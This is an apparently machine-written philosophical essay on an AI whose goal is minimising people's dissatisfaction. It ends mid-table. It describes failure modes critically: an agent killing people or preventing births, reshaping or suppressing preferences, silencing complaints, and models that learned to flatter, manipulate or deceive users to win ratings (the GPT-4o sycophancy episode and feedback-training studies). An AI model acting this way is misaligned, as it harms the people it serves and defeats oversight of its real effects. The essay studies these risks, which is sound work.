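# Minimising dissatisfaction as the goal of a benevolent AI, and whose preferences it should count

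## What it means for an AI to minimise dissatisfaction

A benevolent AI is an artificial agent whose purpose is to do people good. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, usually define this purpose in terms of people's preferences. A person prefers one outcome to another when they rank it higher, even if they never feel or state the ranking. One proposal gives the agent the goal of making people, taken together, as little dissatisfied as possible. The agent has to pursue this goal while knowing only part of what people want.

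Most of the words in that goal need a definition before anyone could build the agent. Defining "people" means listing who counts. "Dissatisfied" has at least three meanings, which lead to different judgements in ordinary cases. The option that suits one person best may suit her neighbour worst, so "taken together" requires an aggregation rule, which turns many people's scores into one ranking of the options. An agent that knows only some of people's preferences, or knows them only with some probability, acts under partial information, so it also needs a way to choose when the scores are uncertain.

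One reason to start from people's preferences, given in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that humans are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not, so human objectives are the ones to serve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the wider approach "preferentist". When several people are involved, it usually holds that an AI should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that most alignment work assumes something like this, and they reject it. Adding up the preferences that people report may miss what is good for those people, or what they could accept, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather hold each system to norms that the affected parties have negotiated for its particular role. An AI that minimises dissatisfaction optimises a different quantity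 but still starts from preferences, so their objection applies to it as well.

### Three senses of dissatisfaction

Felt dissatisfaction is the unpleasant experience of not having what one wants. A frustrated preference is one that is not fulfilled, whether or not its holder knows. A shortfall is the gap between what a person would most want and what they get.

A husband may be happy in his marriage and never learn that his wife has been having an affair for years. He feels no dissatisfaction, but he has a frustrated preference if he wants a faithful wife and not merely the belief that he has one. Philosophers who think well-being consists in getting what one wants interpret such cases this way. On the standard version of their theory, as Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, what matters is whether the desired state of affairs occurs, and the person need not know about it or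 feel anything. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) makes the same distinction. The husband also has a shortfall, equal to the gap between the marriage he would most want and the one he has.

Choosing between felt dissatisfaction and the other two senses means taking a side in an old dispute about well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective-list theories (on which some things are good for people whether they want them or not). Hedonists count only pleasant and unpleasant experience, so they have to say that nothing has yet gone wrong for the husband. The usual test of hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would replace its user's real life with a pleasant simulated one. According to the Happier Lives Institute, most people recoil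 from it, mainly because they want to do things and not just experience doing them. Many philosophers think the example refutes every theory that looks only at mental states, though Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, warns that its implications are more complex than people usually realise.

An AI that minimises felt dissatisfaction has good reason to help the wife keep her secret. It may also find it easier to alter the husband's mind than his circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes how recommender algorithms that maximise clicks already do something similar, learning to manipulate users into clicking more predictably. Clicks are not feelings, so this is only an analogy, but in both cases the system improves its score by changing the person.

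A shortfall-minimising agent would not necessarily expose the affair. Disclosure cannot undo it, so if the husband wants fidelity and peace of mind, silence at least preserves his peace of mind. If he would rather know the truth about his own life, even if it made him miserable, then telling him reduces the shortfall. The agent would have to find out which he prefers, and it could hardly ask him directly without revealing the affair.

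The opposite case is a woman who grumbles every morning about her job, her bus and her coffee, but would change none of them. Kowalski (1996), in *Complaints and complaining*, defines complaints as expressions of dissatisfaction "whether subjectively experienced or not", which people make to vent emotions or to achieve something within themselves or with others. So the woman may feel no dissatisfaction, or she may be irritated for ten minutes a day. Either way, she has no frustrated preference, and her shortfall is zero. *Mountains out of molehills*, a study of complaining at work, suggests that people take on the role of complainer and use complaints to protect their view of themselves. If she uses her grumbling this way, an AI that fixed the bus to silence her could create a shortfall where there was none.

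The meaning of "would change nothing" matters here. Someone who turns down every other job on offer may expect those jobs to be as bad as her own. She would most want a good job, so she still has a shortfall, and she refuses the offers only because none of them seems better.

In both cases, frustrated preferences and shortfalls are equivalent tests of whether something is wrong, but different measures of how much. Simply counting frustrated preferences treats a missing bicycle like a missing job, and Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, use this example to show that no sensible theory can just count. The usual fix is to weight each desire by its strength. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, starts from a theory of this kind, on which a person's welfare at a moment is the total intensity of their satisfied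 desires minus the total intensity of their frustrated ones.

Even when desires are weighted by intensity, treating satisfaction as all-or-nothing can lead to a contradiction for a person who wants to be badly off. Suppose the person's other desires contribute a total of −6 to their welfare, and their desire for a welfare level below zero has intensity 10. If this desire is satisfied, their welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, which is above zero, so the desire is not satisfied. If it is frustrated, their welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, which is below zero, so the desire is satisfied. Skow avoids the contradiction by letting satisfaction and frustration come in degrees.

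For mathematical convenience, Skow treats a partly satisfied desire as not frustrated at all, but he regards it as an equally good convention to say that a desire satisfied to degree *s* is frustrated to degree 1 − *s*. A shortfall works like the second convention, because anyone who gets less than they would most want has some shortfall.

That makes the shortfall a demanding measure, and it may not always pick out something bad. *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (Heathwood 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, in which you are drinking a decent red wine that you like but wish it were a finer one. Sumner thinks that you merely lack a good. Shelly Kagan similarly objects that, in general, not getting what you want means missing an improvement, which is not by itself positively bad for you.

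Heathwood replies with a pair of sunless days. On one you want sun, and on the other you do not care. The day on which you do not care is neutral for you, the day on which you want sun seems worse than that, and so it must contain something worse than neutral. The reply seems strong enough to show that an unmet desire could be a real bad. Heathwood claims no more for it, and in the end he tentatively prefers a different view, on which the bad thing is getting what one is averse to. If Kagan and Sumner are right, an agent that minimises shortfall will work on the wine drinker's missing vintage as though it were relieving a harm. A shortfall of 3 can be a slightly disappointing dinner or a toothache, and the number alone does not distinguish them. (Antifrustrationism, Christoph Fehige's view that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference and a frustrated one is worse, is one attempt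 to say what is at stake.)

From here on, "dissatisfaction" without a qualifier means the shortfall. This definition gives the right result for both the husband and the complainer. The shortfall also has a size, which an agent needs to weigh one person's loss against another's.

### The shortfall as a formula, and a town hall

Write $u_i(x)$ for the value that person $i$ puts on outcome $x$, and $u_i^*$ for the value that the same person puts on the outcome they would most want. The person's dissatisfaction with $x$ is

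$$d_i(x) = u_i^* - u_i(x).$$

It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the person values $x$ as highly as the outcome they would most want.

Suppose an AI has to choose one use for a town hall: concerts, a study room or a market. It takes four residents into account, and each gives a value of 10 to the outcome they most want. Chloe gives 10 to the study room and 1 to concerts, so concerts leave her with a dissatisfaction of 10 − 1 = 9. Dev most wants the hall closed, which is not an option. He gives the study room 9, so even the available use he likes best leaves him with a dissatisfaction of 1.

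| Use of the hall | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Study room | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Market | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

Under the total rule, the agent chooses the option with the smallest sum of dissatisfaction, which is the study room, at 13 points. Ana and Ben bear 12 of those points.

The sizes of the scores matter here because a majority vote based only on how each resident ranks the three uses would not settle the choice. Ana and Ben put concerts first, the market second and the study room last, while Chloe and Dev have the reverse order, so every pair of options ties two to two.

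Scoring a decision by its distance from an ideal is an old idea in management science. *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* (Yu, 1973) introduced a "utopia point" for a group and the "group regret" of a decision, which depends on the distance function used. A utopia point of this kind gives each person the best that any available decision could bring them. Dev's ideal would then be the study room instead of the closed hall, and each of his scores would drop by 1. All three totals would also drop by 1, so the study room would still be chosen.

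There is still a case for measuring from the closed hall, because people have preferences about things that nobody can bring about. Greaves and Lederman borrow an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which a sick person would prefer to be well although no available option would cure them. If we measured that person's dissatisfaction against the best available treatment, they would count as fully satisfied once they received it, even though they were still ill. But once the ideal may lie outside the options, it is hard to say where to stop. Dev might like a closed hall and a free house even better. Someone who would always prefer more money has no most-wanted outcome and therefore no $u_i^*$. Anyone who builds the formula into a machine must first decide which outcomes can count as a person's ideal.

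The formula also assumes that a person's preferences fit on a single scale. Greaves and Lederman mention someone who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. No option ranks highest in this circular ranking, and no set of numbers can represent it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more common difficulty that people may hold values they cannot weigh against each other at all. A resident who cares about both music and quiet, but cannot weigh one against the other, does not have a score of 6 for the study room until some procedure forces her to give one.

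### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Minimising dissatisfaction requires someone to decide whose dissatisfaction counts, how to measure it and how to combine the measurements. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation. He argues that designers of AI systems that follow a society's combined ethical views cannot leave these decisions to the system. The same decisions arise for an AI that works from preferences.

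Someone has standing if the system takes their preferences into account. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev have standing, but a neighbour who is not listed in the table does not, however badly the concerts would disturb her. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Only the passengers have standing, although the pollution affects everyone else too.

Measurement is how the system finds out what those with standing prefer. It might ask them, watch what they do, count their votes or scan their brains. These methods can give different results for the same person. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that followed a record of her driving would speed, while one that followed her answers to a questionnaire about how she ought to drive would save energy, and each method arguably reflects her true view.

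Measurements of people's preferences can differ enormously. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the rates range from −6% (the future matters more than the present) to infinity (the future does not matter at all). He attributes much of the spread to differences in method. The husband and the complainer present a similar problem. An AI that measured dissatisfaction by counting complaints would wrongly give him a score of zero and her a high one.

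Aggregation combines the individual scores into one ranking of the options. The total rule does this for the hall, but there are other rules. Baum points out that using the strength of preferences as well as their order makes the designers' task harder, because they must then measure strength and compare it between people.

If Ana adds 5 to every value she reports, the 5 cancels in the formula and her dissatisfaction stays the same. If she doubles every value, her dissatisfaction doubles even though her preferences haven't changed. So the total of 13 for the study room means something only if one point of Ana's dissatisfaction is as large as one point of Dev's. Treating them as equal is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about how large one person's dissatisfaction is relative to another's.

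Greaves and Lederman think it implausible that such comparisons are never true. A donor who gives up five dollars towards a mosquito net loses far less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain. But they doubt that the comparison can be based on preferences alone, since Ana's preferences form one ranking and Dev's another, with no obvious link between the two. The hall example assumes that the residents' points are comparable. Even on that assumption, the study room might not win if the AI used a rule other than the total rule, didn't know every score, or counted a different group of people from these four residents.

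## Whether less dissatisfaction is the same as more satisfaction

An agent that minimises dissatisfaction chooses the same option as one that maximises satisfaction, as long as the same people exist with the same preferences. The two can choose differently when they can change who exists or what people want. The agent that minimises dissatisfaction can then reduce it without helping anyone.

### Where the two goals agree

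A person's satisfaction with an outcome is the value they put on it, $u_i(x)$. Adding up everyone's dissatisfaction gives

$$D(x) = \sum_i \bigl(u_i^* - u_i(x)\bigr) = \sum_i u_i^* - \sum_i u_i(x) = C - U(x).$$

Here $U(x)$ is total satisfaction and $C$ is the total value of everyone's ideals. If the people and their preferences are fixed, $C$ is the same for every option, so the option with the smallest $D$ also has the largest $U$. For the four residents, $C$ is 40. Their total satisfaction is 23 for concerts, 27 for the study room and 24 for the market. Subtracting each from 40 gives the earlier dissatisfaction totals of 17, 13 and 16.

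This result holds even if the agent is uncertain about what people want. The agent may not know $C$, but the expected value of $C$ is the same whichever use of the hall it picks, so $C$ still cancels. The proof does depend on adding across people, however. An agent that considers only the most dissatisfied person can disagree with one that considers only the least satisfied person, unless everyone's ideal has the same value, as it does in the hall example.

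Less dissatisfaction also means more satisfaction in a model of how to share out indivisible items. A person is satisfied about an item if they receive it or something they prefer to it, and dissatisfied about it otherwise. Someone who ranks five items and gets only their second choice is satisfied about four and dissatisfied about one. The two counts always add up to five, so lowering one raises the other.

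All of this fails if the agent's choice affects $C$. Suppose the agent can influence whether a fifth resident, Eve, ever exists. She would give the study room 8 and her ideal 10. Adding her would raise total satisfaction with the study room from 27 to 35, but it would also raise total dissatisfaction from 13 to 15. An agent that maximises satisfaction would therefore choose for Eve to exist, and an agent that minimises dissatisfaction would not. Even if the study room were Eve's ideal, the second agent would be indifferent to whether she exists, because she would add nothing to total dissatisfaction.

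### Antifrustrationism

Whether the agent should welcome Eve depends on whether a satisfied preference is good in itself or merely avoids something bad. The formula implies the second view, because a person who has everything they want contributes zero, and so does a person who never exists. Fehige (1998) defends this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*.

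Fehige assumes that the goodness of a world depends only on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied or frustrated. Antifrustrationism also needs the premises that adding a preference and satisfying it does no good, and that adding a frustrated preference does harm. If both are true, a world with no frustrated preferences is as good as a world can be, however few satisfied ones it contains.

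The claim that creating and satisfying extra preferences does no good rests partly on an example from Fehige. Someone paints the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red, so she gains a preference that is already satisfied. "Have we really done her a favour?" Fehige asks. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz 2023) discusses this case alongside an older one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He imagines injecting someone with a drug whose only effect is that she wakes each morning with a strong desire for more of it, which she can satisfy at once. Parfit thinks it implausible that the injection benefits her.

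Not everyone has this reaction. Heathwood argues in *The Problem of Defective Desires* that pointless desires and artificially aroused ones, and Kate's wish is both, pose no problem for the theory that people do well by getting what they want. Heathwood also gives a more appealing example, introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish that they come to love, which seems to do them good. An antifrustrationist can reply that the friend already wanted to enjoy life and that the hobby satisfies this older preference. This reply works for most hobbies, but it makes the view hard to test, because almost anything new that a person welcomes satisfies some general wish they already had.

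One can also reject the assumption that only preferences matter. As Dietz notes, a person who does not care about much of anything plausibly lacks something important. This person scores nearly perfectly under antifrustrationism. Many such people wish they cared more, which is a frustrated preference, but a person who has stopped wishing even for that has no frustrated preference to count.

Kagan and Sumner deny that the wine drinker is harmed, so they would reject the premise that giving someone a new frustrated preference harms them. More often, critics accept the premise but object that satisfied preferences should be treated the same way. Dietz argues that if giving someone a new frustrated preference harms them, there is some pressure to say that giving them a new satisfied one benefits them.

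One defence of the unequal treatment compares three outcomes that differ only in a single preference. In *satisfied*, the preference exists and the world fulfils it. In *frustrated*, it exists and the world partly fails to fulfil it. In *absent*, it never exists. When all three are available, choosing *frustrated* is a mistake because the person would have preferred *satisfied*. Choosing *absent* is acceptable because the relevant preference does not exist in that outcome, so the choice goes against no preference.

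Getting from here to antifrustrationism requires the further claim that *absent* is still better than *frustrated* when *satisfied* is impossible. The usual justification is that the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on what else is available. The argument depends mostly on this step. Someone could think it wrong to leave a preference slightly unmet when it could be fully satisfied, yet think a slightly unmet preference is better than no preference when full satisfaction is impossible.

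Antifrustrationism protects people's existing preferences against one kind of trade. If satisfying a preference counts as a gain, an agent might deny Chloe her study room, give her several new wishes that are easy to satisfy, grant them all, and count the result as an improvement. On Fehige's view, granting the new wishes can never make up for denying the old one. But the view can also recommend leaving an existing preference partly unmet to avoid creating a new one that would also be partly unmet.

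The view is also very pessimistic. Dietz points out that it makes a perfectly satisfied life no better for a person than never having been born, and a life with a single unsatisfied desire worse. Fehige accepts this. Knutsson (2019) goes further in *The world destruction argument* and denies that positive well-being exists. He reports that even at major accomplishments he has mainly felt relief, sometimes with excitement about what to do next, and that none of these feelings seemed above neutral. People who remember such moments differently have little reason to agree with him, and he concedes that the dispute may come down to how people choose to label experiences.

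Few philosophers have gone this far. *Antifrustrationism*, an old research page from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists eight critiques of the view and one favourable treatment, Karlsen's *Is God Our Benefactor?* (2013). Karlsen argues that causing someone to exist cannot benefit them, and that if antifrustrationism is correct, the idea of a benevolent creator is incoherent.

Can we refuse Kate the pill without accepting all this? The philosopher Brian Barry thought it good to satisfy the desires people already have, but held that one could be neutral about creating new desires that are then satisfied. Dietz calls this the reactive view and contrasts it with the proactive view, on which new satisfied desires do benefit a person. Antifrustrationism appears to support the reactive view. Dietz borrows a comparison from Peter Singer, in which a new desire is a debit and satisfying it only cancels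 the debit. So the pill does Kate no good, but once she has taken it, repainting the tree green would harm her.

Dietz nevertheless thinks that antifrustrationism misses the point of the reactive view, which was to respond to whatever people care about. Antifrustrationism instead holds that frustration is bad for people whether or not they care about avoiding it. An agent that aims to reduce frustration can do so by fulfilling a preference, but also by getting rid of the preference or the person who has it.

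### Removing the people

No use of the hall gets the four residents' total dissatisfaction below 13. But if the agent stopped counting people once they were dead, the deaths of all four would bring the total to zero, because no one's dissatisfaction would be counted.

Philosophers have long made this point against negative utilitarianism, the theory that one should minimise suffering or negative well-being. The total rule is a theory of this kind if a shortfall counts as negative well-being. According to the world-destruction argument, negative utilitarianism is false because it has the monstrous implication that anyone able to kill everyone painlessly ought to do so. Knutsson traces the argument to Ingemar Hedenius, who published it in Swedish in 1955 against his own moral theory, and to an English version by R. N. Smart in 1958. In a harsher variant, the world has become a paradise with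 only some brief, mild suffering left, and the theory still implies that one should kill everyone.

Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, is no safer. It implies that killing everyone on Earth and replacing them with beings whose total well-being was slightly higher would be right, even if Earth were already a paradise without suffering. Dale Jamieson described a version of this replacement argument in 1984, and Knutsson complains that the academic literature has barely mentioned it since, while the argument against negative utilitarianism keeps reappearing.

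In some cases, only the traditional theory recommends the killing. If the present population has 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and its replacements would have 500 and 200, the killing raises total well-being from 60 to 300 but increases suffering fivefold. Knutsson finds this kind of killing more objectionable than killing to prevent something worse. Killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is among the kinds that people accept most readily, and creating happier beings seems a much weaker excuse.

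He also doubts that killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, and if all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again. He considers AI one of the more feasible ways to cause human extinction, but an AI that killed humanity might then create vast numbers of sentient beings as it spread through space, so a negative utilitarian has reason to fear it. These arguments are empirical, so an agent that came to believe the opposite would lose its reason not to kill everyone.

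Knutsson's comparison shows persuasively that replacing the minimising goal with a maximising one does not by itself avoid the problem. But he concludes only that the two theories are about equally vulnerable, which is little reassurance to someone deciding whether to give either to a powerful machine.

A more direct defence is that people want to live. Suppose each of the four residents rates their ideal at 10 and being killed at −1,000. If the agent keeps counting their preferences after their deaths, killing them produces a total dissatisfaction of 4 × 1,010 = 4,040, far more than even the concerts would. The dead feel nothing, but their shortfall still counts because, like the deceived husband's, it does not have to be felt. An agent that minimised felt dissatisfaction would not have this reason to avoid a painless killing.

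This defence protects people only as far as they have preferences about their future, and Dietz mentions newborn infants, carefree teenagers and heartbroken lovers as people who may have no significant ones. Enough future generations would also outweigh it. If every generation of four residents had a dissatisfaction of 13, then 311 generations, counting the present one, would add up to 4,043, just over the dissatisfaction from killing the people alive now. The defence is much weaker against an agent that kills nobody and merely arranges for no more children, since people who never exist have no wish to be born. The only objections would come from people alive now who want children or want humanity to continue.

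Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that reasons in roughly this way. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, and anti-natalists usually ask people to stop having children without calling for anyone's death. The superintelligence knows more than humans do about science, ethics and human minds, and Metzinger stipulates that it fully respects human interests, so there is no alignment problem. It starts from the human value of maximising happiness, but finds evidence that sentient creatures suffer far more than they realise and that people already treat relieving suffering as more urgent than adding to happiness. It concludes that it should minimise pain and consciously experienced preference frustration.

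The machine also knows that "no entity can suffer from its own non-existence", so it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. In Metzinger's story, humans cannot see this because of what he calls existence bias, an evolved drive to do almost anything to go on existing. He predicts that they would declare war on the machine.

Metzinger attaches no probability to the scenario and calls it a cognitive tool. He also allows that its main empirical premise, that lives contain so much hidden suffering, may be false, or that people could make it false. In an alternative, Scenario 2, the superintelligence helps people change the functional architecture of their own brains so that their lives have a positive balance. Wild animals would still suffer, and the machine might be unable to help them.

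Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, objects that the story leaves out the decisive step, in which the machine's creators decide what "ethics" or "altruism" means. They must do this first because there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. If they told it to infer people's values from their choices, it could never conclude that a general will to live is a bias, because that will would be part of the data. If they told it to work out what people would want when better informed and more consistent, they would have to choose among many ways of resolving people's inconsistencies. Gloor agrees that the concept of existence bias has substantial merit, but he thinks that an account of people's interests that considers only suffering and happiness leaves out their life goals and the things that give their lives meaning.

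Gloor would prefer a future that has broad support, comparatively little suffering and safeguards against catastrophic mistakes. Requiring broad support most probably rules out universal anti-natalism, though it might allow Scenario 2. His reply works against the suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover anti-natalism for itself. It is weaker if the creators have already told the machine to minimise total dissatisfaction over everyone who will ever exist, because the machine would then prefer an empty world without any further judgement about suffering or bias.

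### Changing the preferences

Only Chloe and Dev mind the concerts. If the agent talked them out of minding, concerts would score 0 and beat the study room.

Chloe and Dev could stop minding concerts in at least two ways. They could come to love concerts and give them 10 each, which would raise the residents' total satisfaction with concerts to 40. Or they could stop caring about the hall, and give 0 to every use of it and to its closure. Total satisfaction with concerts would then be only 20, less than the 27 that the study room provides if the agent changes nobody's preferences. An agent that maximises satisfaction would therefore try to convert Chloe and Dev but would avoid making them apathetic. An agent that minimises dissatisfaction has no reason to prefer conversion to apathy, so it would choose whichever was easier.

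John Rawls had already accused desire-based utilitarianism of something like this. Its followers, he wrote, must be ready to abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever doing so promises more satisfaction overall. Barry introduced his distinction to answer Rawls. He argued that it is good to satisfy the wants a person actually has, so replacing them with wants that are easier to satisfy achieves nothing.

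Dietz discusses a case that illustrates the charge, which Dale Dorsey adapted from Richard Arneson. A man dreams of Olympic-level sporting achievement and will have mixed success. A pill would replace this dream with a desire to be merely competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily satisfy. The pill would lower his dissatisfaction, but Dorsey thinks taking it would be a terrible tragedy, even though he grants that it would raise the man's overall well-being score. Dietz thinks Dorsey is wrong to grant this, because anyone who sees a tragedy here must surely think the pill makes the man worse off.

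The before and after scores may not be comparable. In *What Will Be Best for Me?*, Baumann (2018) argues that when a big decision changes a person's preferences and standards of a good life, the person may have no reason to choose one option over the other, because the options are not comparable in the relevant sense. If he is right, the fall in Chloe's score from 9 to 0 does not show that she is better off, since the two scores rest on different standards.

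People also lower their standards on their own. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form in response to limits on what they can have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has no shortfall, but only because he has stopped wanting the grapes. Elster distinguishes this process, which happens without the person's control, from deliberately trying to want things that one can get.

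In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. Sen thinks that people who have long been deprived may learn to expect little and complain little, so he does not conclude that the widows were healthier. The survey recorded what people said about their health, so it cannot show how much their underlying preferences had changed. But an agent that minimised dissatisfaction could easily conclude that the widows needed no help. It would also have a motive to keep people from learning about better lives, since that knowledge could create new dissatisfaction.

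Still, the agent cannot ignore a preference just because it was formed in a bad way. Dietz imagines someone hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may not have benefited her, but getting the book does, now that she wants it. By the same reasoning, once the agent has made Chloe want concerts, putting them on would benefit her, and anyone who examined only her present preferences would find nothing wrong.

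### Quieting the signal

An agent can also lower its measured score without changing the people or their preferences. Suppose it learns of dissatisfaction only through a complaints form. Concerts produce a recorded total of 17, all from Chloe and Dev. If the form stops working, the recorded total falls to 0 but the actual total remains 17. Flattery could have the same effect if it left Chloe and Dev pleased with the agent but no better off.

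Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

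The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. Because the update combined several changes, it is unclear how much of the damage came from the ratings alone.

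A controlled experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) isolates the effect better. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest. Further safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. The users were language models, and the researchers set the 2% figure, so it does not estimate how many real people are vulnerable.

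Evidence from real users suggests why their ratings could push a model the same way. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who dealt with a sycophantic model became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, even though it had left them further from their goal if they wanted to settle their quarrels.

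In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model partly to attract "love" reactions from users, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. These reactions rose by 28% in live tests. They also warn of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and say that the objectives need careful balancing. The rise in reactions does not by itself show how much less dissatisfied users became.

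### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to count only the preferences that people hold now. The agent would list the people alive today and what they want, and judge every option by that list, including options that kill people or change their preferences. Chloe would stay on the list with a 9 beside her name even if the agent killed her or changed her mind. $C$ is therefore fixed again, and minimising dissatisfaction is again equivalent to maximising satisfaction.

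The drawback is that the agent ignores preferences that people will certainly have later. Dietz gives the example of saving money that you don't care about now but know you will want in the future, which is surely good for you. A bystander who knows that the hypnotist will succeed, and who orders *The Song of Roland* in advance, also seems to do the subject a favour, but an agent working from a list of present desires would have no reason to order it. The list would also leave out people not yet born.

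A more refined version leaves out only those future preferences whose existence depends on the agent's own choice. Under this rule the bystander may count the coming desire for the book, but the hypnotist may not count it as a reason to hypnotise. Dietz develops a theory along these lines but sees a drawback, which is that a person's well-being then depends on who is evaluating it and when. The same life could be going well from the bystander's point of view and badly from the hypnotist's. A powerful AI faces a further difficulty, because the more it can influence what people will want, the more of their future preferences the rule excludes. An AI that influenced nearly everyone could count little besides present preferences.

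Another repair is to count people's preferences about their own preferences. Chloe may want to remain someone who cares about studying, so converting her would frustrate that wish. The agent could still help a smoker who wants to lose the craving. This fits our ordinary judgements well, but it assumes that people have settled views about what they should want, which many do not. It also assumes that the agent leaves those views alone. An agent able to make Chloe love concerts may also be able to make her glad that she does. Asking what she would endorse after informed reflection does not solve the problem either, as Dietz argues about a closely related proposal. Her present self may reject a change that her converted self would approve of, so someone still has to decide which of them to consult.

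One could instead forbid the agent to influence preferences at all. Taken literally, this rule would make the agent useless, because even telling Dev about a concert or teaching Chloe an instrument may change what they want. A workable rule would have to distinguish honest information and persuasion from manipulation. Total dissatisfaction is no basis for that distinction, since both can lower it equally, so the agent's designers would need another value, such as respect for autonomy. Dietz thinks that such reasons are real but must be weighed against gains in well-being, so a large enough gain could outweigh them. An absolute ban on manipulation would avoid that, but the agent would sometimes have to accept a higher total of dissatisfaction than it could otherwise achieve.

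None of these repairs stops an agent from lowering measured dissatisfaction without fulfilling people's preferences. A perfect list of present preferences doesn't help if the agent learns whether it has fulfilled them only from ratings that it can improve by flattery. It would need evidence that it cannot influence, such as a later check on whether a booking exists or a quarrel has ended. Such checks take time and money, and they are hardest for preferences whose fulfilment leaves no visible trace.

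## Ways of combining many people's dissatisfaction

Suppose the agent leaves the four residents and their preferences alone, and has an accurate score for each resident. It still has to combine the scores, and different reasonable rules for doing so lead to different uses of the hall.

### Three rules for the hall

The total rule, as before, minimises

$$\sum_i d_i(x).$$

The worst-off rule chooses the option whose most dissatisfied person is least dissatisfied, which means the smallest

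$$\max_i d_i(x).$$

A rule between them chooses the option with the smallest sum of squares,

$$\sum_i d_i(x)^2.$$

| Use of the hall | Total | Largest single score | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts | 17 | 9 | 145 |
| Study room | 13 | 6 | 73 |
| Market | 16 | 5 | 66 |

The study room wins under the total rule, and the market wins under the other two. The market's total is 3 points higher, but nobody's score for it is above 5. Squaring gives each extra point more weight when a person is already more dissatisfied. Raising someone's score from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum of squares, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds 11.

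The agent could raise every score to a power other than 2 before adding. A power of 1 gives the total rule, and very high powers give almost the same ranking as the worst-off rule. In the hall example, the agent's choice switches from the study room to the market at a power of about 1.7.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use a similar family of formulas for satisfaction, which includes the average and the minimum as special cases. They cite results in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, to argue that under common assumptions the family covers every reasonable rule. Those assumptions don't determine which formula to use. That choice depends mostly on how far one can measure people's satisfaction and compare it between them.

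### Comparing one person's points with another's

All three rules rely on interpersonal comparisons, though of different kinds. The total rule requires the agent to know how Ana's loss compares in size with Chloe's gain, while the worst-off rule only requires it to know who is most dissatisfied.

Small errors can change the result. If one of Ana's points were worth 1.7 of anyone else's, the totals would be 17 for concerts, 17.2 for the study room and 18.8 for the market, so concerts would win with the lowest total.

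People may well use a ten-point scale differently. In *Group modeling* (2004), a study of how a television could choose programmes for several viewers, Masthoff points out that a 7 from someone who is always negative may be higher praise than a 9 from someone who likes everything. A common remedy is to rescale the scores. For example, the agent could divide each resident's scores by that resident's highest score, which is 6 for Ana and Ben, 9 for Chloe and 8 for Dev.

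| Use of the hall | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Total (before rounding the scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Study room | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
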